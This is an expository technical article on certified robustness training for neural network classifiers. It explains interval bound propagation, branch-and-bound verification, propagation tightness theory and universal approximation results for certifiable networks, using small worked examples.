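# Can neural networks be trained for certified robustness without the strong regularisation that tight interval bounds impose?

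## Certified training, interval bounds and the question they raise

Certified training aims to produce neural networks for which a computer program can prove, one input at a time, that no change within a small, stated limit will alter the prediction. It is a response to adversarial examples, which are inputs that differ from ordinary ones by an amount a person would hardly notice but that a network misclassifies. An attacker can usually turn an image that an undefended classifier gets right into such an example.

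Certified networks classify ordinary, unaltered images markedly worse than conventional networks do. Most of the successful methods rely on interval bound propagation (IBP), which computes guaranteed limits on a network's outputs with little computation. Training until those limits are accurate heavily restricts the weights. This is a form of regularisation, which narrows the choice of weights beyond what fitting the data requires. A little regularisation often helps a network, but here it is strong enough to reduce accuracy, and it is not obvious that provable robustness needs that much.

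### The worst-case loss

A classifier takes an input x, such as the pixel values of an image, and computes a score for each class, called a logit. It predicts the class with the highest logit. The perturbation radius ε is the largest change allowed to any single input coordinate, so the permitted inputs form a box around x. At ε = 2/255, a common setting, all the colour values in an image can change at once, each by up to two of its 255 steps in either direction. The network is robust at x if it predicts the correct class for every input in the box. This is often easier to work with in terms of the margin, which is the correct class's logit minus a rival class's logit. The network is robust at x if the smallest margin against any rival, anywhere in the box, is above zero.

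Ordinary training lowers the average of a loss, a number that grows as the network's scores favour wrong classes. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the worst input in the box in place of the original one:

minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of max { L(f(x′), y) : |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every i }

Here θ denotes the weights of the network f, y the correct class and L the loss. The inner maximum is the worst-case loss, which the strongest possible attack would achieve. The outer minimisation trains the network against that attack. If the average worst-case loss after training is close to zero, hardly any input still has a harmful perturbation.

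The inner maximum is hard to compute exactly. The networks use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), a neuron that outputs its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise. With the on-off state of every neuron fixed, the network is a linear function and easy to minimise or maximise, but n neurons have up to 2ⁿ on-off patterns. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, so no known algorithm avoids exponential running time in the worst case. Their solver postpones splitting into on and off cases and often avoids most of the splits, and it handled networks of 300 ReLUs from a prototype collision-avoidance system for aircraft. Image classifiers are larger. The smallest one that Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) trained in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably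 Robust Models* has about 8,300 hidden neurons, and training would require the exact maximum for every image in every step. Verifiers have improved a great deal since then, but Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, still describe the harder instances as often infeasible on a reasonable computing budget.

Every practical method replaces the worst-case loss with something it can compute. Adversarial training uses the loss at one point in the box, chosen to have a high loss. The usual attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts somewhere in the box, then repeatedly moves every coordinate a small step in the direction that raises the loss and returns any coordinate that has left the box to the edge. Since the final point lies in the box, its loss cannot exceed the maximum over the box. Adversarial training therefore minimises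 a lower bound on the worst-case loss.

PGD gives only a lower bound on the worst-case loss, so even many failed attacks do not prove that a network is robust. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual test images and found that the final losses clustered closely, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no gradient-based attack would do much better, but conceded that isolated, much worse points could exist. Gowal and colleagues give an example in which a small network still classifies a handwritten eight correctly after 200 PGD steps from each of ten starting points, but exhaustive search of the same box of allowed perturbations finds a version that the network misclassifies as a two.

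Certified training approaches the maximum from above. It computes a number that the loss cannot exceed anywhere in the box, and minimises that. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, sets out the resulting chain:

loss at the attacked point ≤ worst-case loss ≤ certified upper bound

Lowering the right-hand end also lowers the middle, but lowering the left-hand end may not, because the size of the gap is unknown.

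An upper bound is sound if it holds for every network and every input. Early certified training used only sound bounds. Many later methods train on an unsound loss, an approximation that can fall below the true worst case. The proof of robustness is still valid because it comes from a verifier run on the finished network, and only the verifier has to be sound. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025) divide the field into these two groups and describe the unsound one as more effective.

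### Interval bound propagation

To get an upper bound, one replaces the set of values that a layer can produce with a simpler set that contains it, called a relaxation. IBP uses the simplest relaxation, a box with one lower and one upper limit per neuron, and passes it from layer to layer.

For a linear layer, with weight matrix W and bias b, take an incoming box with centre x and radius δ (a vector with one half-width per coordinate). The outgoing box has

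- centre Wx + b
- radius |W|δ, where |W| is W with every entry made positive.

The absolute values appear because each output is a weighted sum. The sum is largest when inputs with positive weights are at their upper limits and inputs with negative weights are at their lower limits, and smallest when these positions are reversed. A weight's sign therefore affects only which end of the input's interval gives each extreme. For a ReLU, applying the function to the lower and upper limits separately turns an interval [l, u] into [max(l, 0), max(u, 0)].

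After the last layer, IBP gives a lower bound on the correct logit and an upper bound on each of the others. The IBP loss is the ordinary loss applied to this most pessimistic combination. It takes about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network, so it is practical inside a training loop.

Mao, Balauca and Vechev illustrate the method with the toy network y = 2 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂), where both inputs lie in [−1, 1]. The sum lies in [−2, 2], so the ReLU output lies in [0, 2], and so does y. This bound on y is exact, since y reaches both 0 and 2.

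It does not always go so well. Consider a network with two hidden values and a margin,

h₁ = x₁ + x₂, h₂ = x₁ − x₂, margin = h₁ + h₂ + 3,

again with both inputs in [−1, 1]. Adding the hidden values cancels x₂ and leaves a margin of 2x₁ + 3. Its smallest value is 1, at x₁ = −1, so the input is robust. IBP computes the hidden layer first. The centre is (0, 0), the radius is |1| + |1| = 2 in the first coordinate and |1| + |−1| = 2 in the second, and so both h₁ and h₂ lie in [−2, 2]. The second layer adds the radii: the margin has centre 3 and radius 4, which gives the interval [−1, 7]. The lower limit is −1 and the proof fails.

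Each of the two steps gives the tightest possible box, but combining them loosens the bounds because a box records the range of each coordinate, not which values can occur together. Here h₁ equals −2 only when x₂ is −1, and h₂ equals −2 only when x₂ is +1, yet the box for (h₁, h₂) contains the point (−2, −2). In this example, one could avoid the problem by multiplying the two layers into one before computing any bounds. Gowal and colleagues do this at the end of the network, where they fold the subtraction of logits into the last weight matrix. Hidden layers normally have a ReLU between them, so they can't be merged this way. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with a ReLU in which the rival logit stays at least 0.3 below the correct one throughout the box, while IBP can only guarantee that it is at most 0.6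 above.

### Branch and bound

A verifier such as IBP is incomplete: when it fails to find a proof, the network may be robust or not. A complete verifier settles the matter, given enough time. Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, showed that several complete verifiers, which their inventors had described in quite different terms, follow one scheme. For robustness it goes like this:

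1. Compute a lower limit on the margin with some relaxation. If it is above zero, the proof is done.
2. Otherwise look for an actual input with a margin below zero. If there is one, the network is not robust.
3. If neither works, split the problem into cases, and treat each case in the same way. Drop every case whose lower limit is above zero.
4. Stop when no case is left, or when one of them yields a counterexample.

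Splitting helps because relaxations get more accurate on smaller problems. The failed example shows this well. Cut the range of x₂ into two halves and apply IBP to each: the lower limit on the margin rises from −1 to 0. Cut it into quarters and the limit is 0.5 in all four, which completes the proof with the very relaxation that could not manage it in one go. (Cutting x₁ in half instead would have gained nothing, because the half with negative x₁ still gives −1. Much of the craft in these verifiers lies in choosing what to split.)

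An image has thousands of input coordinates, so splitting the input box quickly becomes impractical, and verifiers for image classifiers tend to split on neurons instead. A ReLU is unstable if, over the perturbation box, the computed lower bound on its input is below zero and the upper bound is above zero. A stable ReLU acts as a fixed linear function over the whole box, so it needs no splitting. For an unstable ReLU, the verifier can consider the on and off cases separately.

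Bunel and colleagues illustrate this with two neurons, a = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and b = ReLU(−x₁ − x₂), an output y = −a − b, and inputs between −2 and 2. The claim to prove is y > −5. Both neurons are unstable, with inputs anywhere in [−4, 4], so IBP allows a and b to be 4 at the same time and gives a lower bound of −8. A single split on a is enough to prove the claim. If a is on, x₁ + x₂ is not negative, so b must be zero and y is at least −4. If a is off, only b contributes, and y is again at least −4.

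But each further split can double the number of cases. A verifier's running time depends on how many unstable neurons it has to split and how soon the bounds in each case become tight enough that the case needs no further splitting. Evaluators therefore set a time limit per image and count an image as uncertified if the verifier hasn't certified it by then.

This is why the literature reports three accuracies. Standard accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that the network classifies correctly. Adversarial accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried, and it can only overestimate true robustness, since a stronger attack might succeed on more images. Certified accuracy is the share for which a verifier proves the correct class throughout the perturbation radius, and it can only underestimate true robustness. True robustness lies between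 the last two, and for some networks the gap is large. Mao, Balauca and Vechev, for example, used PGD to train a network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs. The network withstood attack on 72% of the test images at ε = 2/255, but their verifier certified none of the first ten it was given, with 1,000 seconds for each. They report its certified accuracy as roughly zero. Ten images are a small sample, and the verifier could not decide in the time allowed, so the result does not show that the network is fragile. Certified accuracy depends on the verifier and the time limit as well as the network.

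### Two meanings of "tight"

Papers on certified training use the word "tight" constantly, and in at least two senses that are easy to mix up.

Relaxation tightness compares different relaxations on the same network. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, took one conventionally trained network for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and recorded what share of the images each relaxation could certify as the radius grew. The area under that curve is their measure of tightness. IBP scored 0.73, the lowest of the relaxations they compared. CROWN, which bounds each neuron by sloping lines and so keeps track of how neurons depend on one another, scored 3.36. On a network that nobody has trained with IBP in mind, then, IBP is a loose relaxation. (It is also, awkwardly, the one that gives the best results when used for training.)

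Propagation tightness compares networks under a fixed relaxation. It is the width of the smallest box that contains all the network's real outputs, divided by the width of the box that IBP computes, so a value of 1 means that IBP is exact. In the example with two hidden values, the margin really ranges over [1, 5] and IBP gives [−1, 7], so the ratio is 4/8, or 0.5. Mao, Müller and colleagues introduced this measure, and they distinguish it from that of Shi and colleagues (2021), who use "tightness" to mean just the width of the IBP box. Halving all the weights of a network without biases narrows the IBP box but leaves propagation tightness unchanged, because the true box narrows by the same factor.

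The distinction between the two senses explains how IBP can be the loosest of the common relaxations and still give bounds close to the truth on IBP-trained networks. Gowal and colleagues compared the error rate that IBP alone could guarantee on such networks with the rate from a solver that needs far more computation but is exact when it finishes in time. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, the rates were 8.21% with IBP and 8.05% with the solver. The agreement was weaker on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, where they were 55.88% and 49.98%. The comparison is also coarse, because an image with a comfortable margin is certified even if its box is much too wide. Still, IBP does far better on these networks than on ordinary ones, where its bounds are usually too wide to prove anything.

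Training changed the weights between the two situations, while IBP stayed the same. The failed example can be repaired in the same way by setting h₁ = x₁ and h₂ = x₁ and keeping the margin at h₁ + h₂ + 3. The margin is still 2x₁ + 3 for every input, but IBP now puts both hidden values in [−1, 1] and the margin in [1, 5], which is exact, so the proof succeeds. The two networks compute the same function and differ only in whether their weights rely on cancellation. Propagation tightness is therefore a property of the weights, and it can differ greatly between networks with identical behaviour.

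In this tiny case, removing the cancellation had no drawback. The low standard accuracy of IBP-trained networks suggests that this does not hold in general. Mao, Müller and colleagues attribute the lost accuracy to the regularisation that tight IBP bounds impose.

### The question in its parts

The first part of the question is whether high certified accuracy requires high propagation tightness. If IBP were the only verifier, the IBP box would at least have to be narrow enough to keep each margin above zero. But a verifier with better relaxations and case splitting can certify networks on which IBP fails, as both small examples above showed. It still fails on some networks, including the PGD-trained network for CIFAR-10. So some property must make a network verifiable in reasonable time. It could be moderate tightness, a small number of unstable neurons, or something else that IBP training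 produces as a side effect.

Tight bounds are not sufficient for certification. If we change the constant in the repaired example from 3 to 1, IBP is still exact, but the worst-case margin is now −1, so the network misclassifies some inputs in the region. A more useful question is whether, for a network that already trains reasonably well, tightening the bounds further keeps raising certified accuracy, or whether the worse fit to the data eventually outweighs the benefit of tighter bounds.

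The remaining option is to change the training objective. To avoid the strong regularisation, it would have to produce networks whose robustness a branch-and-bound verifier can decide within its time limit, without requiring the IBP bounds themselves to be tight. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) observe in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* that all the leading methods now combine adversarial training with IBP bounds instead of using pure IBP training. Several do so through an expressive loss, in which one parameter moves the objective continuously from the adversarial loss to the IBP loss. These methods weaken the regularisation but do not remove it, and De Palma still finds that verifiability significantly reduces standard accuracy.

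Kaulen and colleagues point out that every method has settings that trade standard accuracy against certified accuracy. Most papers report a single setting per method, often one tuned for certified accuracy, so a new objective can look better than an old one merely because it was reported at a different point on the same trade-off. Kaulen and colleagues compare whole trade-off curves instead, and they judge recent progress to be smaller than the published figures suggest, particularly at larger radii.

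## Theory: what exact interval bounds demand of a network's weights

IBP could not certify the small network with h₁ = x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = x₁ − x₂ because the network's weights relied on cancellation. Mao and colleagues, who introduced propagation tightness, asked how much cancellation a network can keep while its IBP bounds remain exact. They worked out the answer for deep linear networks, which are chains of weight matrices without biases or ReLUs. IBP goes through such a chain layer by layer and loses track of cancellation just as it does in a real network, although the chain has little practical use as a classifier because a single matrix could compute the same function. A ReLU network also behaves like a linear one as long as none of its neurons switches on or off.

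The paper appeared at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2024, and its authors have since revised it. They report that they have formalised all the theorems and proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. If the formal statements match the printed ones, there is little doubt that the conclusions follow from the assumptions. The Lean proofs do not show that real networks satisfy those assumptions, some of which are demanding.

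### Two radii for one network

In this example, the linear network has two layers, W₁ and W₂, and the input box has centre x and half-widths ε. The weight from input j to hidden neuron k is wₖⱼ, and the weight from hidden neuron k to output i is vᵢₖ.

The smallest box around the outputs is easy to find here. Multiply the matrices first, which gives the single layer W₂W₁, and apply the rule for one layer. The radius is |W₂W₁|ε. IBP instead computes a box for the hidden layer, with radius |W₁|ε, and passes that on, which gives |W₂||W₁|ε. Both boxes have the centre W₂W₁x. Written out for output i, the radii are

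best radius = Σⱼ εⱼ · |Σₖ vᵢₖwₖⱼ|

IBP radius = Σⱼ εⱼ · Σₖ |vᵢₖwₖⱼ|

Each product vᵢₖwₖⱼ corresponds to one path through the network, from input j through hidden neuron k to output i. The formulas for the best radius and the IBP radius differ only in when the absolute value is taken. The best radius adds the signed products first, so a path worth +1 and a path worth −1 cancel, whereas the IBP radius adds the absolute values of the products, so no paths can cancel.

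In the small network, W₁ has the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), and W₂ is (1, 1). The constant 3 in the margin only moves the centre, so it can be left out. The product W₂W₁ is (2, 0), so with half-widths of 1 the best radius is 2. The product |W₂||W₁| is (2, 2), so the IBP radius is 4. The excess comes entirely from x₂, whose two paths to the margin have weights of +1 and −1.

Longer chains work the same way, because one can treat the first layers as a single matrix and add the next. For L layers, the best radius is |W_L ⋯ W₁|ε and the IBP radius is |W_L| ⋯ |W₁|ε.

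Propagation tightness, τ, is the first of these radii divided by the second, computed separately for each output. It is again 0.5 for the example. In a linear network, τ does not depend on the input box's position or overall size, and Mao and colleagues therefore call it global, but it can depend on the box's shape. In the example, τ is 1 if only x₁ varies and 0 if only x₂ varies, because the margin does not depend on x₂. Image benchmarks use the same half-width for every coordinate, which fixes the shape.

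Rescaling a layer's weights leaves τ unchanged, so training can raise τ only by changing the weights' signs or relative sizes.

### When the two boxes coincide

A network is propagation invariant if the IBP box equals the best box for every input box. This would be a very useful property. If the outputs are the margins against each rival class, the network is robust exactly when the best box lies entirely above zero, so IBP alone would settle every case and branch and bound would be unnecessary. (Exact boxes for the individual logits would not be enough. Two logits can have overlapping ranges and still never change order, because they rise and fall together.)

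For two layers, the condition on the weights follows directly from the two formulas. The boxes coincide for every choice of ε only if, for each output i and each input j,

|Σₖ vᵢₖwₖⱼ| = Σₖ |vᵢₖwₖⱼ|.

If this equality failed for some pair, the interval bounds would not be exact for a box that is wide only in coordinate j. By the triangle inequality, the left side never exceeds the right, and the two are equal exactly when no two terms have opposite signs. So a two-layer linear network is propagation invariant if and only if, for each input and output, all nonzero paths between them have the same sign.

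Networks with no negative weights have exact interval bounds, but they perform badly. Mao and colleagues therefore asked whether exact bounds require ruling out negative weights altogether. Strictly speaking they do not, but the condition for exactness is more restrictive than it may seem.

### How few signs remain free

If a propagation-invariant network has no zero weights, then for any hidden neuron k, entry (i, j) of the end-to-end matrix W₂W₁ has the same sign as vᵢₖwₖⱼ, the value of the path from input j to output i through k. For two outputs i and i′ and two inputs j and j′, the product of the four path values through k contains each of the weights vᵢₖ, vᵢ′ₖ, wₖⱼ and wₖⱼ′ twice, so it is positive. An even number of the four corresponding entries of W₂W₁ are therefore negative, and the signs of any three determine the sign of the fourth.

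Mao and colleagues illustrate this on their conference poster with the matrix whose rows are (1, 2) and (−3, 4). It has one negative entry, so no two-layer network with non-zero weights can have both this end-to-end matrix and exact IBP bounds.

For a d × d matrix, one can freely choose the signs of the 2d − 1 entries in the first row and first column. These determine the remaining signs, block by block. With ten inputs and ten outputs, 19 of the 100 signs are free, which leaves about 520,000 possible sign patterns out of roughly 10³⁰.

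The condition means that any two rows of the matrix must have either the same pattern of signs or exactly opposite patterns. If raising one input raises outputs A and B together, then every other input must also move A and B in the same direction. The outputs therefore fall into at most two groups. A two-layer network with non-zero weights is propagation-invariant exactly when reversing the signs of suitable inputs, hidden neurons and outputs makes every weight positive. Mao and colleagues describe the condition as stricter still for more than two layers, since more paths have to agree in sign.

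This argument depends heavily on the assumption about non-zero weights. Let the first layer be the identity, so that each hidden neuron copies one input, and let W₂ be the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (−3, 4). Only one path of non-zero value connects each input with each output, so nothing can cancel and IBP is exact, even though the end-to-end matrix breaks the sign rule. The poster gives the matrix as a counterexample without mentioning the assumption. The conference version of the theorem required certain columns of W₁ and rows of W₂ to be "non-zero", which a reader could take to mean that each has at least one non-zero entry. On that reading, the identity layer refutes the theorem. The current version excludes this case by requiring these weights to be non-zero for every hidden neuron.

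A network can break the sign rule and still have tight bounds even when none of its weights is exactly zero, as trained weights hardly ever are. Replacing the zeros in the identity layer with 0.01 makes every weight non-zero, but the sign rule is still broken, so the network cannot be propagation invariant. Even so, τ is 1 for the first output and 0.98 for the second, where the best radius is 6.93 and the IBP radius is 7.07. A τ of 0.98 is about as high as in the tightest IBP-trained networks in the experiments of Mao and colleagues. The count of 19 signs out of 100 therefore applies at τ = 1 exactly and need not hold even slightly below it.

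A high τ rules out strong opposing paths between the same input and the same output. A network can avoid such paths by aligning the signs of its weights or by giving the inputs separate hidden neurons. Using separate neurons restricts the end-to-end function much less, but it requires a wider network.

### Tightness before training

Networks start out far from exact. Training usually begins from random weights, and Mao and colleagues computed τ for a two-layer linear network whose weights are independent draws from normal distributions with mean zero. Let d be the number of hidden neurons, so that d paths connect each input with each output. The values of these paths have random signs. Their sum grows only like √d, because most of it cancels, while the sum of their absolute values grows like d. With 500 hidden neurons and weights of variance 1, the sum has an expected absolute value of about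 17.8, against about 318 for the sum of absolute values. The general formula is

τ(d) = √π · Γ((d+1)/2) / (d · Γ(d/2)) ≈ √(π/(2d)),

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial. (Strictly, this is the ratio of the two expected radii. The average of τ over many random networks can differ a little.) At width 500 it comes to about 0.056, so the IBP box is typically some eighteen times too wide. Quadrupling the width halves τ.

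Depth does more damage. One can group the layers in pairs, and each pair contributes at least the looseness of its own two layers. For L layers whose narrowest hidden layer has width d, this gives

τ ≤ τ(d)^⌊L/2⌋,

where ⌊L/2⌋ is half the number of layers, rounded down. At width 500 the bound is about 0.00018 for six layers and 0.0000006 for ten. Mao and colleagues measured the same pattern in randomly initialised convolutional networks, with and without ReLUs: τ fell polynomially with width and exponentially with depth.

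The variance of the weights does not appear in these results, as expected from the effect of rescaling. Shi and colleagues (2021) proposed an initialisation that sets the variance so that the IBP box keeps a constant width from layer to layer, and most later work has adopted it. It gives training a reasonable starting point, but since it changes only the variance, it leaves the bounds as inaccurate as before. When Mao and colleagues initialised networks this way, the IBP loss improved slightly with depth while τ dropped by orders of magnitude, so the drop was not visible from the loss alone.

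### Does IBP training raise tightness?

There is a simple reason to expect IBP training to raise τ. The ordinary loss of a linear network depends only on the end-to-end matrix. The IBP loss also depends on the IBP radius and grows with it. If training finds other weights with the same end-to-end matrix and a smaller IBP radius, the ordinary loss stays the same, the IBP loss falls, and τ rises.

Actual training changes the function and the bounds together, so Mao and colleagues looked for a statement about gradients. Let W\* = |W_L ⋯ W₁| and W† = |W_L| ⋯ |W₁| be the matrices that give the best radius and the IBP radius. Let R(ε) be the average cross-entropy loss (the usual loss for classifiers) computed from the IBP box with half-widths ε, so that R(0) is the ordinary loss. In its current form the theorem has these conditions:

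- Every input coordinate lies between −1 and 1.
- Every entry of W† is positive, and a single number τ > 0 relates the matrices, W\* = τW†. Mao and colleagues call this homogeneous tightness.
- W\*, W† and τ are differentiable at the current weights.
- For some c with 0 ≤ c < 1 and for every entry, the gradient of W\*ᵢⱼ divided by W\*ᵢⱼ is at most c times as long as the gradient of W†ᵢⱼ divided by W†ᵢⱼ.
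- 2Mc(1 + c) ≤ 1 − c, where M is the largest row sum of W\*. It suffices that c ≤ 1/(1 + 4M).

The conclusion is that

⟨∇(R(ε) − R(0)), ∇τ⟩ ≤ 0 for every ε ≥ 0,

where ∇ denotes the gradient with respect to the weights and ⟨ , ⟩ the inner product. R(ε) − R(0) is what the IBP loss adds to the ordinary loss. A small gradient-descent step on this extra part alone does not, to first order, lower τ.

The proof uses the fact that τ can rise through either a larger W\* or a smaller W†. If W\* barely changes with the weights, a weight change that raises τ must do so mainly by shrinking W†, and a smaller IBP box means a smaller extra loss. The weight change also shifts the logits at the unperturbed input, which could cancel this reduction, but the condition on M keeps the shift small enough to prevent that. An earlier proof split the radius into small steps and expanded the risk to first order in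 each. The poster mentions only the gradient condition, in words.

The conditions are hard to meet. Homogeneous tightness fails even in the small example, where W\* is (2, 0) and W† is (2, 2), so the ratio is 1 for one input and 0 for the other. The gradient condition is even harder to meet. Let M be the largest absolute value that any logit can reach for inputs between −1 and 1. If M is 10, c can be at most about 0.046, so the best box's relative sensitivity to the weights must be less than a twentieth of the IBP box's.

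In a two-layer network whose weights are all separate parameters, the gradient condition can't hold. The derivative of Σₖ vᵢₖwₖⱼ with respect to vᵢₖ is wₖⱼ, and the derivative of Σₖ |vᵢₖwₖⱼ| is the same up to sign, so the two gradients have equal length. Since W\*ᵢⱼ is never larger than W†ᵢⱼ, dividing by W\*ᵢⱼ makes the left side at least as large as the right, and the condition fails for every c below 1. With three or more layers, the condition can hold, for example if two large weights of opposite sign in the middle layer cancel in the end-to-end matrix. The theorem therefore covers only rather special networks, and it doesn't account for the effect of the ordinary loss, which may well lower τ. Measurements on trained networks, where the effect is large, are better evidence that IBP training tightens bounds.

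### Width and the cost of a bottleneck

Giving separate inputs separate hidden neurons, as the identity layer does, requires a wide network. Another theorem of Mao and colleagues specifies the role of width more precisely. They observe that image data tend to occupy far fewer dimensions than an image has pixels. If the data lie in a k-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space, a linear network can compress each point to k numbers and reconstruct it exactly. The reconstruction is x̂ = UₖUₖᵀx, where the k columns of Uₖ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace.

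Individual points survive this, but boxes do not. For randomly oriented directions, the expected IBP radius after reconstruction is ck times the original, with

c = 1/d + 2(d − 1)/(πd),

which approaches 2/π, or about 0.64, as d grows. If d goes to infinity while k stays fixed, the expected radius of the best box approaches (2/√π) · Γ((k+1)/2)/Γ(k/2) times the original, which is roughly √(2k/π). For k = 100 and a very large d, the IBP box is about 64 times as wide as the input box and the best box about 8 times. Dividing one limit by the other gives exactly the formula for τ at initialisation, with k in place of the hidden width. Random directions cause the same amount of cancellation in both settings.

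So a bottleneck that loses no information about the data still inflates the box of perturbations around each image. With k = d the problem can disappear, because Uₖ can then be the identity, which returns the input box unchanged. Mao and colleagues conclude that sufficient width is essential for tight bounds after training. Width doesn't guarantee tight bounds, though, because training must also find directions that keep the coordinates separate. With random directions, the first part of the theorem still applies at k = d, and the IBP box for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 colour values, would be about 1,956 times too wide.

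Low reconstruction error is also only a proxy for good classification performance, because a classifier can discard most of its input. Still, experiments with IBP-trained networks favour width over depth, consistent with the theorem.

### From linear networks to ReLU networks

With ReLUs, τ varies from input to input, and finding the best box usually takes too much computation. Mao and colleagues therefore define a local tightness for each input x. They remove every neuron that is off at x, which leaves a linear network, and take the τ of that network for equal half-widths. This compares how fast the best box and the IBP box begin to grow as ε rises from zero.

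With ReLUs on both hidden neurons of the small example, local tightness depends on the input. At (1, 0) both neurons are on, the paths from x₂ cancel as before, and local tightness is 0.5. At (0, 1) the second neuron is off, so only the paths through the first remain and local tightness is 1. At (−1, 0) both are off, so neither box grows and the ratio is undefined.

The definition is exact for vanishingly small boxes that change no neuron's state. In the networks and at the radii common in this literature, only about 1% of neurons are unstable. To measure the resulting error, Mao and colleagues computed the true tightness of a small three-layer convolutional network with mixed-integer linear programming, an exact method that represents each neuron's on-off state as a binary variable. On MNIST, the relative error of local tightness was at most 0.5% up to ε = 0.05 and reached 2.2% at ε = 0.1.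 On CIFAR-10, it stayed below 0.3% for a network trained with PGD, while for an IBP-trained network local tightness consistently overestimated the true value by about 1.2%.

These errors are small compared with the differences in τ between training methods. The range of ε tested on CIFAR-10 is less clear. Mao and colleagues write that the error stays low even at ε = 0.01, which they call larger than 8/255. But 8/255 is about 0.031, so one of the two figures must be wrong. If 0.01 is right, the test covers the common radius of 2/255 but not 8/255. They also did not run this check on the seven-layer networks behind most published results.

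The initialisation result is similar for ReLU networks. At random weights, about half of the hidden neurons are off, so a two-layer ReLU network of width d is about as tight as a linear network of width d/2, and therefore about √2 times as tight as a linear network of width d. Simulations on MNIST gave factors of 1.417 for a fully connected network and 1.423 for a convolutional one, compared with the theoretical 1.414. At width 500, τ rises from 0.056 to about 0.08, so the bounds are still very loose.

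In a two-layer ReLU network, the sign condition is sufficient but not necessary for IBP to be exact. If all paths between any given input and output share a sign, raising that input always moves the output in the same direction, whichever neurons are on. The output is therefore lowest at one corner of the input box, where every hidden neuron sits at the limit that IBP uses for the lower bound. The same holds at the opposite corner for the upper bound, so IBP is exact on boxes of any size.

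The restriction on what the network computes is now a real one. No network of this kind can represent |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which falls and then rises. For the obvious two-neuron version on [−1, 1], IBP gives [0, 2], while the true range is [0, 1]. (What deeper networks with nearly exact bounds can compute is a question for universal approximation theorems.)

Linear networks cannot show such a loss of accuracy, because every linear function has a version with exact IBP bounds. If the network is wide enough, one can put an identity layer in front. The linear theorems therefore explain why IBP bounds are loose and which arrangements of weights make them exact, but they do not prove that exact bounds reduce accuracy. Mao and colleagues offer the sign constraint as an explanation of the accuracy loss that they and others observe in ReLU networks. This is plausible, but it rests on those experiments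 as well as on the theorems. In an earlier abstract, they suggested that training methods might avoid the strong regularisation that tight IBP bounds require. In the conference abstract, they claimed only that the results may guide the development of new methods. The second wording is safer as far as the theorems go, because none of them concerns the verifiers that certify networks with loose IBP bounds.

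In *On the Convergence of Certified Robust Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2022) studied IBP training of a randomly initialised two-layer ReLU network with the logistic loss, the two-class counterpart of cross-entropy. They proved that if the network is wide enough and the perturbation radius small enough, gradient descent on the IBP loss converges to zero robust training error with high probability. In that setting, any constraints that IBP training places on the weights do not stop the network from fitting its training data robustly. The theorem does not establish how accurate the network would be on new images.

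## Theory: which functions a certifiable network can compute

A two-layer network that satisfies the sign constraint has exact IBP bounds, but it cannot compute |x|. A deeper network might still compute or closely approximate |x| in a form that IBP can bound tightly. If so, certifiability limits only which networks one can use. If not, there are functions that no certifiable network can compute, however it is trained, and an accurate image classifier might be one of them.

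### Approximating any continuous function

Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019), in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*, proved that no continuous function is out of reach if one accepts a small error. Take a continuous function f on a closed, bounded region and any tolerance δ > 0. Then there is a ReLU network n such that, for every box B in the region,

[l + δ, u − δ] ⊆ IBP bounds of n on B ⊆ [l − δ, u + δ],

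where l and u are the smallest and largest values of f on B. When B is a single point, this reduces to the classical universal approximation theorem, by which some network stays within δ of f everywhere.

Suppose f is the margin of a classifier that is robust at some image. The minimum of f over the perturbation box is then positive, and if δ is smaller than this minimum, IBP proves that n is robust at that image too. A test set has finitely many images, so a single δ can be small enough for all of them. Therefore, for any continuous classifier and any test set, some ReLU network reaches the same robust accuracy, and IBP alone can prove it. The theorem limits only the absolute error, so propagation tightness need not be close to 1 on these boxes.

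The proof uses extra ReLUs to cut off the excess in loose bounds. One example, which Baader, Mirman and Vechev also use, is the function that is 1 for x ≤ 0, 0 for x ≥ 1 and 1 − x in between. The network ReLU(1 − x) − ReLU(−x) computes it, but on [−1, 1] IBP gives the bounds [−1, 2]. The network 1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(1 − x)) computes the same function, but its IBP bounds on that interval are exact, [0, 1], because the inner ReLU removes values below 0 and the outer one removes values above 1.

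The construction for a general f goes as follows:

1. Cut the range of f into horizontal slices of height δ/2, so that f is its minimum plus the sum of the slices.
2. Lay a grid over the inputs, fine enough that f changes by at most δ/2 from one grid point to the next.
3. For each slice, take the grid rectangles, of every size, on which f lies above the slice. For each rectangle, build a small network that outputs 1 on it and falls to 0 before the next grid line.
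4. Add up these bumps, clip the sum at 1, and multiply by δ/2. Then add up the slices.

If f is well above a slice throughout a box B, one of the rectangles contains all of B. IBP gives exactly 1 for that rectangle's bump, the other bumps cannot subtract anything, and the clip brings the total back to 1. (Bumps on single grid cells would not be enough. If B straddled two cells, neither bump would be 1 on all of B, and IBP bounds each bump separately, so it would not capture that one takes over where the other stops.) If f is well below the slice throughout B, every bump is 0 there. Only the few slices near l and u can have loose bounds, and the clip limits the error from each slice to that slice's height.

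### The difficulty of finding the network

*Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues, 2020) extended the theorem from ReLUs to most activation functions in use, including the sigmoid and tanh. The extended theorem requires only that copies of the activation can be combined into a function that never decreases and levels off on both sides, like the clip built from ReLUs.

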